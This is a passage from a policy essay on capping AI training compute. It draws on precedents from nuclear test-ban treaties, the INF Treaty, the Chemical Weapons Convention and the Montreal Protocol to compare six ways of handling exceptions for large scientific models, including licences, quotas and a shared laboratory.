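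Article III left out explosions for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union had used nuclear devices to put out oil-well fires and hoped to use them to dig a canal that would send northern river water towards Central Asia. If it could set off a blast of any size by declaring it peaceful, the limit on weapons would mean little. The negotiators had not solved this problem as a summit approached, so they left it to a second treaty.

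The *PNE Treaty* (1976), on peaceful nuclear explosions, took 18 months to negotiate. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, the United States and the Soviet Union worked hard to find a way of allowing larger peaceful explosions without helping weapons designers, and found none. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions For Peaceful Purposes* states that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful device and that of a weapon. The treaty therefore limits each peaceful explosion to 150 kilotons, the same limit as for weapons tests. It leaves anything larger for the parties to consider "at an appropriate time to be agreed".

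The two treaties avoid judging intent by counting any explosion at a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007), an account by a Soviet negotiator, concedes that a country could still hide a weapons test among its peaceful explosions. But we can infer that it would gain little, since it could lawfully test a device of the same size at its test site. A uniform compute cap is supposed to make misdeclaring purpose pointless in the same way.

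Purpose still mattered a little. The treaty bans any explosion without a peaceful application, and an agreed statement rules out using peaceful explosions to develop new devices. At the larger explosions, observers could check that the surroundings matched the stated purpose. Even if they misjudged this, the yield limit still applied.

### Group explosions

Digging a canal takes more than 150 kilotons, so engineers wanted to fire a row of devices almost at once. The treaty defines this as a group explosion if successive blasts are no more than five seconds apart and the devices form a chain with no link longer than 40 kilometres. A group could total up to 1,500 kilotons, as long as no single explosion in it exceeded 150.

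Distant instruments register only the combined shock of a group, so one oversized device could hide among smaller ones. The Soviet Union therefore accepted foreign observers at explosions on its own soil, which it had never done in an arms control agreement before. The 1976 rules increased the checks with the planned total:

| Planned total yield | Checks by the other side |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 kilotons | Distant instruments, plus data from the country carrying out the explosion |
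| 100 to 150 kilotons | The same, plus observers if the two sides agree that they are needed |
| 150 to 500 kilotons | Observers by right, who measure each explosion in the group |
| 500 to 1,500 kilotons | The same, plus seismometers around the site to detect any undeclared explosion |

To measure each explosion, the observers had sensors in the hole with the device, which recorded how fast the shock wave travelled. They could not look inside the canister or see any design documents. The host, for its part, worried that the visitors' equipment might be spying. So the visitors delivered two identical sets in sealed containers. The host picked one for the explosion and could keep the other for up to 30 days afterwards. Inspectors of AI chips could use the same trick to reassure a company about their meters. (The application to chips is a suggestion.)

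The group rule itself transfers less well to AI training, because ten runs that each continue from the last can make one very large model, whereas ten 150-kiloton blasts don't make a 1.5-megaton warhead.

### Did the limit hold?

Both countries observed the limit from 1976, although neither treaty came into force until December 1990. Ifft points out that they therefore accepted the limit without exchanging the data that everyone thought necessary to check it.

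Seismometers thousands of kilometres away gave only rough estimates of yield, because the same explosion produces a stronger signal in hard rock than in soft. The main Soviet test site had harder rock than the American one. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) argue that failing to allow for such differences led to overestimates of Soviet yields and false claims of cheating. Slow code could similarly mislead an inspector trying to measure training compute.

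Timerbaev counts 13 American inquiries about Soviet tests and 8 Soviet inquiries about American ones up to early 1985. The two sides had expected some tests to exceed the limit by accident, since even the testers could not predict yields exactly. They agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would call for consultation but would not count as violations.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation. It found that the record was consistent with either full compliance or a few slight breaches. The clearest known test above the limit may have been American. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and Timerbaev cites an interview in which the head of the Soviet team said the Nevada explosion reached 180 kilotons.

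New protocols in 1990 gave each side the right to measure at close range the shock wave of any explosion above 50 kilotons. The Committee judged that concealing a large violation would then take a long, costly and risky effort. One scheme involved muffling a 300-kiloton blast in an enormous cavity, which would take years to dig and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Negotiators had chosen a rule that did not depend on purpose, but the US Senate still would not ratify it for 14 years, until there were instruments in the ground. Some of the delay was political. Van der Vink and Paine argue that people who wanted to keep testing exaggerated the uncertainty of the measurements. Companies that want to keep training could oppose a compute cap in the same way.

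The limit did very little to hinder peaceful uses. The Soviet Union carried out 124 peaceful explosions between 1965 and 1988, most of them small and the largest around 140 kilotons. The largest of the 27 American ones was 105 kilotons. In *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), the US government said its research had found no application that seemed both technically feasible and economically viable. Ifft writes that the treaty on peaceful explosions was "never really used", because both countries had lost interest in large ones.

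### India's test and the complete ban

In May 1974, while the American negotiators were in Moscow, India set off a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. India later built nuclear weapons. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not bind India, but its 150-kiloton limit would not have stopped a first test anyway, since the Hiroshima bomb yielded only about 15 kilotons. A uniform limit removes the incentive to lie about the purpose of a large explosion, but it doesn't address dangers that begin well below the limit. A compute cap has the same weakness if algorithmic progress makes small models dangerous.

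India's test also shows why an exemption for peaceful explosions becomes harder to defend as a ban gets stricter. When weapons tests and peaceful explosions have the same size limit, a country gains almost nothing by declaring a weapons test peaceful. If weapons tests were illegal at any size, a peaceful explosion would be the only lawful way to set off a device, so weapons designers would have a strong incentive to seek one. The US government's 1976 explanation listed this among the unsolved problems of a complete ban. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty addressed it by prohibiting all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. That treaty has never entered into force, although the United States and Russia both stopped testing in the early 1990s.

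### Missiles by range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Despite its name, it also covered missiles with conventional warheads. The same missile can often carry either kind, and an inspector can't easily tell from outside which one it carries. Range was also closely tied to the danger. Scher and colleagues note that people saw these missiles as destabilising because they left so little warning time.

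The two countries gave up more here than they had with peaceful explosions, because conventional missiles of this range are useful to an army. They kept similar weapons on ships and aircraft, which reduced the loss.

The INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles from Europe but did not last. The United States accused Russia of cheating, a charge that the Heritage Foundation's *Alleged Russian Violations of Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* quotes from the government's Nuclear Posture Review. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after a dispute over how far a Russian missile could fly. Because the limits applied whatever warhead a missile carried, inspectors did not have to determine whether it was nuclear, but the two governments could still disagree about its range.

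### One tonne of the most dangerous chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a test of purpose with a cap. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents such as sarin. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a country may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and only in amounts the purpose justifies. Even then, it may not hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Cold War arsenals ran to thousands of tonnes, so a country that lied about its purpose but kept to the cap would still have far less than an army would want.

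The equipment rules make the one-tonne limit hard to exceed. A country's main production site may not use a reaction vessel larger than 100 litres or run its production lines continuously. Other approved sites may make up to 10 kilograms a year, and laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare anything.

At the main site, inspectors' stated aim is to check that the declared quantities are correct and do not exceed one tonne. At the smaller approved sites, they must also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody diverts the chemical to another use. An AI authority could similarly count compute everywhere and judge purpose only where the count is not enough.

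The parties have relaxed the rules once for a harmless use. A country must normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical abroad, which made it hard for medical laboratories to get the tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, that they needed. Countries can now give notice at the time of transfer if the saxitoxin is for medical use and weighs no more than 5 milligrams. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* dates this change to October 1999. Because the exception limits both purpose and amount, a country that lied about the purpose would gain very little.

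This limit also restricted little legitimate activity, because one criterion for Schedule 1 in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Chemicals* is that a chemical has "little or no use" for permitted purposes. The best-known breach was a sarin attack in 2017, which international investigators blamed on Syria. Syria had joined the convention four years earlier, and the breach did not involve a laboratory exceeding the one-tonne limit.

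### How far does the comparison go?

Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent for numerical caps in general. It is a weaker precedent for applying one cap to narrow and general AI alike. (The rest of this comparison is a reconstruction.)

Yield measures the danger almost directly, since a 150-kiloton explosion does the same damage whatever its declared purpose, whereas two models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can differ enormously in what they can do. Weapons designers went on producing new warheads under the limit, but a 150-kiloton blast was as powerful in 1990 as in 1976, while the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model every year.

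The nuclear negotiators had another reason to ignore declared purpose: even an honest peaceful explosion could teach its owner something about weapons, because the device was in effect a weapon. That reason mostly doesn't apply to narrow AI, since building an honest weather model does not give its developer a chatbot. The chips are a closer match, because a cluster that trains a weather model can also train a chatbot. For the model itself, the case for a uniform cap has to rest on the risk of false declarations. Inspectors have a better chance of catching those under the MIRI agreement, which would let them see the code and the data, than the 1976 observers had, since they could not look at the device.

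Whether a limit lasts may depend mostly on the value of what it blocks. Peaceful nuclear explosions and Schedule 1 chemicals were worth little, and the limits on them have lasted. Conventional missiles were worth more, and the limit on them collapsed after about 30 years. Three cases can't establish a pattern, and other things went wrong between Washington and Moscow. But governments probably agree to ignore purpose most readily when the legitimate use they give up isn't worth much, so the surviving treaties are weak evidence of what would happen if a compute cap blocked something valuable.

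Scientific models may well be more valuable than canals dug with nuclear explosions, but few of them would currently reach the cap. A compute cap today would in that way resemble the 1976 limit, which was higher than the yield of any peaceful explosion that either side much wanted to carry out. The Soviet Union still saw value in its programme when it signed, and it insisted on a treaty that let the programme continue. If large narrow models turned out to be valuable, governments that had accepted the cap when it didn't restrict anything they wanted to do would press to change it.

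## Which rules lie between one cap and a full exemption?

Suppose a research institute wants to train a model on the genomes of animals, plants and bacteria. Training would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the largest Evo 2 model used, but the law caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. A uniform cap would forbid the model, while a full exemption for narrow systems would allow it. The exemption would also allow any chatbot whose developer could pass it off as a genome model. Lawmakers have at least six options between these two rules.

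The institute could also halve its compute and train a weaker model under the cap. After a refusal, scientists would therefore lose only the difference in performance between the two models, which may have been small for Evo 2.

Only the licence and the reviewed cap have been published in detail. The other four are reconstructed from partial precedents, and their figures are examples.

### A licence with a supervisor on site

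Under a licensed exception, the institute asks an authority for permission to exceed the cap in one named run, and supervisors watch the run from start to finish. The MIRI agreement's carve-out clause could work this way. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four would require an authority to approve training in advance, and seven would put inspectors on site.

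The authority bases its decision on the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors can demand changes as well as refuse approval, so they could make the institute remove text that doesn't belong in a genome collection. If the authority approves a disguised chatbot by mistake, the supervisors have until the end of the run to notice, which is about 12 days on 2,000 H100s at the speed MIRI assumes.

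A developer who lied to get a licence would gain as much compute as the licence allows. The MIRI clause sets no upper limit on an exempt run, but a licence could. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members exempt uses they consider essential. Each exemption covers a specific quantity of one chemical for a specific period, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005). A genome licence written this way would allow at most 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer who lied would get twice the cap.

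The institute would also have to answer hard questions under the Montreal criteria. A use must be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, and there must be no feasible alternative. The applicant must have kept the amount as small as it can, and existing stocks must be unable to meet the need. Under the same tests, the institute would have to explain why it could not adapt the existing Evo 2, which the MIRI agreement would let it keep.

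The Montreal timetable suggests how long a licence could take. A company applies to its own government, which decides whether to forward the request. Requests that reach the secretariat by 31 January go to technical experts, who report by 30 April, and the member states decide at their annual meeting, at least nine months after the January deadline. A request that arrives in February waits another year. On this timetable, the institute would wait between about 9 and 21 months, plus the time its own government took. If genome methods became twice as efficient in that time, the institute could train an equally good model under the cap without the licence.

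In an emergency, the Montreal secretariat can approve up to 20 tonnes before the next meeting, which then reviews the decision. An AI agency could similarly approve small excesses, such as the 7% by which ESM3 exceeded the cap.

### A higher cap for listed fields

The parties could instead list fields in the treaty, each with its own cap. If the list allowed 10²⁵ FLOP for models of DNA, the institute could train its model without proving that anyone needed it. An inspector would only have to check that the data were DNA, which might take weeks.

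The published domain thresholds are stricter than the general ones, as with the 2023 US order's threshold for biology. A genome model could therefore be classed under a hazardous field instead of a favoured one.

Once the authority has accepted the classification, nobody supervises the run. If the classification was wrong, the authority can discover this only from the finished model, if at all. Every developer who successfully makes a false declaration can use ten times the compute the cap allows.

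### A yearly quota for exempt science

A quota limits the total compute that all exempt projects may use. Suppose the treaty allows 10²⁵ FLOP a year and a panel of scientists divides it among applicants. The genome model would use a fifth of the year's quota. ESM3 and the largest Evo 2 model together used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a third of one year's quota.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), the nearest published scheme, proposes yearly FLOP allowances for running models for consumers. It leaves training out because a cap on all AI development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". Al Ramiah and colleagues list usage quotas among the rules a governing body could set, but don't reserve any for science.

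*AI Cap-and-Trade* also distinguishes schemes that cap total emissions from credit programmes, which give each company a baseline and let the total grow. Licences without a quota resemble credit programmes, because the authority could grant many modest licences that add up to a large total.

The quota lowers the risk of a missed violation by admitting fewer projects. In the earlier example of 200 applications a year, screened by an imperfect test, the chance that a false run would pass within ten years was 88%. A quota of 10²⁵ FLOP allows at most ten runs a year above the cap. If the panel drew them by lot from the applications that passed the test, the ten-year risk would fall to about 10%. The risk would be higher if the panel chose on merit, because a dishonest applicant could tailor a proposal to what the panel wanted. Either way, the panel would turn away about 178 of the 188 honest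 projects that passed each year. Current demand is far below 200 applications a year.

A quota alone does not limit the size of any one model, and the danger comes from the largest one. Without a limit per run, one developer that falsely claimed to be training a narrow system could use the whole year's allowance to train a model at ten times the cap. Trading would make this easier, because an AI company could outbid every biology laboratory for allowances.

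The authority could also enforce the quota with hardware. About 320 H100s running all year perform 10²⁵ FLOP at the MIRI speed, so the authority could set aside that many chips and let exempt projects use only those. The genome model would occupy all of them for about ten weeks.

### One shared laboratory

Scientists could take their largest runs to a single facility with international staff. Scholefield and colleagues describe three such proposals. Bilge's treaty would allow only a joint laboratory to train above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would set the boundary by risk instead of compute. The institute could train its genome model only in the joint laboratory under Bilge's treaty or the consortium under Miotti and Wasil's plan.

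All three laboratories would develop advanced AI, while a facility for narrow science could be much smaller. With 1,200 H100s, it could train about 18 genome models of this size a year. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, the chips would cost about $38 million.

A committee would choose the projects, and the institute's staff would run the code themselves. The staff would hold the finished model, and if it turned out to be a chatbot, they could delete it before anyone took a copy. An applicant who made a false declaration would gain almost nothing unless some of the staff helped. However, the institute could not openly release its models, as was done with Evo 2, because this protection depends on keeping them inside the institute.

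Working remotely should be practical. Scher and colleagues already propose that some owners of small clusters move their chips into larger data centres and use them remotely. They do not consider this too onerous because cloud customers do the same. An existing supercomputing centre might not qualify, though, because under the draft, countries should avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers.

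### One cap with a review date

Under a uniform cap with scheduled reviews, the institute must wait to train its model until the parties raise the limit for everyone. Nobody has to judge the institute's purpose, and a developer gains nothing by declaring a false one.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how the parties could relax such a cap in steps. Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. None of them concerns how much the cap hinders science, so the institute would get more compute only when the parties thought it safe for everyone to have more.

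A review might well lower the cap when the institute needs it raised. If the parties cut the cap to a third after a year to offset better training methods, the genome model would need six times the limit instead of twice. MIRI already calls it a gamble to assume that nobody could build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP, so its drafters would be unlikely to double the cap for every chatbot to make room for one genome model.

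If the parties raise the cap too far, every developer can use the extra compute immediately, and lowering the cap later won't undo the training already done.

### More pre-training, less afterwards

The last option sets separate limits for the first training run and for any later training. The institute could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train a model on genomes alone, but nobody could then use more than 10²³ FLOP to train that model further. MIRI's agreement already has the second limit, so this rule would raise only the limit on pre-training.

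The rule works well when the developer is honest and somebody later tries to broaden the model. A company that wanted to turn the finished genome model into a chatbot could use 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what it could lawfully use to train a new chatbot. Some abilities learned from genomes might carry over, as Evo 2's skill at learning from examples suggests, but the model would not have learned English from them.

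A company that hid ordinary text in the genome collection would gain the full 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would have to check the data before the first run, then count later training for as long as anyone had a copy of the model. If the institute published the weights, a group with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. Its violation would do little harm at first, because it would need two years to use even the 10²⁴ FLOP it could lawfully use on a new model.

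By Heim and Koessler's figures, fine-tuning the genome model would usually take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is within the limit. At the highest share of the original training compute they found in an ordinary case, it would take 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly three times the limit.

| Rule | May the institute train its model? | Likely wait | What inspectors see | What a false declarer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
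| Licence with a supervisor | Yes, if approved | 9 to 21 months on the Montreal timetable | Code, data and the partly trained model | Twice the cap, if the disguise lasts the whole run |
| Higher cap for listed fields | Yes, if DNA is on the list | Weeks | A sample of the data | Ten times the cap |
| Yearly quota | Yes, if it wins a share | Up to a year | The same as for a licence, for fewer projects | Twice the cap with a limit per run, ten times without |
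| Shared laboratory | Yes, in the facility | 6 to 12 months | Everything, because the staff run the job | Almost nothing |
| Reviewed uniform cap | No, until the cap doubles | One to five years, or for ever | Total compute | Nothing |
| More pre-training, less afterwards | Yes | Weeks | Data beforehand, later compute afterwards | Ten times the cap if text is hidden in the data, otherwise nothing |

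(The waits are guesses, except for the licence and the reviewed cap, which follow the published timetables.)

### Do exceptions grow?

Critics of exceptions expect each one to create a lobby for the next. The Montreal Protocol gives some evidence against this. UNEP's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* lists the amounts, most of them chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for asthma inhalers:

| Year | Exempt amount (tonnes) | Change in the rules |
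|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 14,281 | Developed countries' ban on producing CFCs begins |
| 2001 | 6,851 | New CFC inhalers must meet the criteria one by one |
| 2004 | 7,720 | None |
| 2005 | 3,321 | Countries must file a plan for ending exemptions for salbutamol, an asthma drug |
| 2009 | 682 | None |
| 2010 | 2,488 | Developing countries' own ban begins |
| 2018 | 65 | None |

The total fell by more than 99%, although it rose between 2001 and 2004 and more than tripled in 2010. Lobbying did not stop the decline, though the figures don't measure how hard manufacturers lobbied.

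The exemption for CFC inhalers lost defenders largely because patients gained a substitute. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998), the European Commission estimated that manufacturers used about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in some 500 million inhalers, and noted that inhalers without CFCs were reaching the market. An exemption for large scientific models may not lose support in the same way. Better methods can replace compute, but scientists may use the compute they save to build bigger models.

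The exemptions also had to be renewed. The parties considered them annually, and from 2005 they refused CFCs for inhalers to any developed country that had not filed its plan for salbutamol. MIRI's clause has no expiry date, so an exempt activity would stay exempt until the agency or a council member acted. An expiry date would be easy to add, and people who wanted an exemption to continue would then have to argue for it.

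The 2010 jump in exemptions is a better warning for AI than the small rise before it, because it came when the ban reached new countries. A lower compute cap would similarly mean that more scientific models needed exemptions.

Exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that the Protocol also restricts, have shrunk too. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8* notes "significant reductions" in requests by many parties, and UNEP reported in 2026 that only one party had an exemption for 2025. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, each round of exemptions took up to three years. A delay that long would stop many AI projects even if no one refused them an exemption.

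### Vetoes

The MIRI agreement gives the United States and China a veto over exceptions. They could use it to block every exception, including the genome licence, or they could trade approvals. For example, the United States might approve a Chinese driving model in return for China approving an American genome model. Both projects might be honest, but the governments would have approved them without judging their safety.

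Some kind of veto is hard to avoid, because each rival needs assurance that the other can't hide a general model behind an exception. Borrowing from the Montreal procedure could discourage governments from abusing the veto. Under that procedure, experts either recommend a request or report that they cannot, before governments decide. A government that blocked a recommended genome model would then have to do so openly, which could hurt its reputation. Finke argues that reputation is the main thing that keeps states to an agreement when they cannot halt each other's AI development. A government that cared little about its reputation could still block the model.

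A quota offers another way out. The two governments would negotiate one number a year, and the panel would choose the projects. A veto over the total would still protect each side, while a veto over individual projects would disappear. (This division of powers is a suggestion.)

### Lists, laboratories and late reviews

A list of fields becomes outdated as models change. If developers added a chat function to a genome model, it would become more general but still belong to a listed field. The Montreal parties faced a smaller version of this problem with inhalers. They defined each product by its brand or company, active ingredient and strength, and required anything approved after 2000 to qualify separately. An AI treaty could also close its list on a fixed date and require new kinds of model to go through the licence procedure. The treaty would then need two procedures, and the most original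 work would go through the slower one.

The opposite worry about shared laboratories is that one institution would control too much. Finke warns that a global AI project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any member state. This objection is much weaker for a science facility with 1,200 chips and no general models, because some existing data centres have more than 100,000 chips. But scientists would still depend on one committee for every large model in their field. Two facilities on different continents would reduce that dependence but double the staff.

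The objection to scheduled reviews is the hardest to answer, because AI changes faster than treaties do. Finke notes that the START nuclear treaty had an initial term of 15 years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty one of 25 years. If training efficiency triples each year, a cap left unchanged for five years would allow general models that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, they would have needed 100,000 times as much.

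Thresholds can be reviewed more often. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler suggested revising them as often as every couple of months. At that pace, even tenfold yearly progress adds only about 50% between reviews, but the parties would have to let approved runs finish. Governments also miss deadlines. Under the Paris Agreement, countries had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, and Finke reports that only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

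Review dates also attract pressure. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to expire can prepare for that day, and that others may work to keep restrictions in place after they have stopped being useful. A review would therefore need evidence that neither group could easily produce to order, such as test results from models that the authority had trained itself. (The remedy is a suggestion.)

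Even a timely cut to the cap may not be enforceable. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less compute, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Controls on chips in known facilities hold up much better, and the shared laboratory relies on those. All six rules need a cap that is low enough to be safe and high enough to enforce, and algorithmic progress narrows the range of caps that meet both conditions.

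### Scoring the rules

In the table below, "missed violations" combines the chance that a forbidden general model gets through with the model's likely size. "Lost science" covers delays as well as refusals. Every score for missed violations is a judgement, because nobody has tested any of these rules on a developer who was trying to cheat. The quota's score relies on the ten-year calculation above, whose inputs are invented.

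| Rule | Missed violations | Lost science | Inspection effort | Basis of the other two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with a supervisor | Medium | Medium | High | Lost science is a judgement based on Montreal's delays. Effort follows from the access the MIRI draft requires. |
| Higher cap for listed fields | High | Low | Medium | Both are judgements. |
| Yearly quota, with a limit per run | Low | Low now, high if demand grows | Medium | Lost science rests on the two known models above the cap. Effort is a judgement. |
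| Shared laboratory | Low | Medium | High | Both are judgements. |
| Reviewed uniform cap | Low while reviews keep up | Medium | Low | Lost science rests on the same two models. Effort follows from counting compute alone. |
| More pre-training, less afterwards | Medium | Low | High | Both are judgements. |
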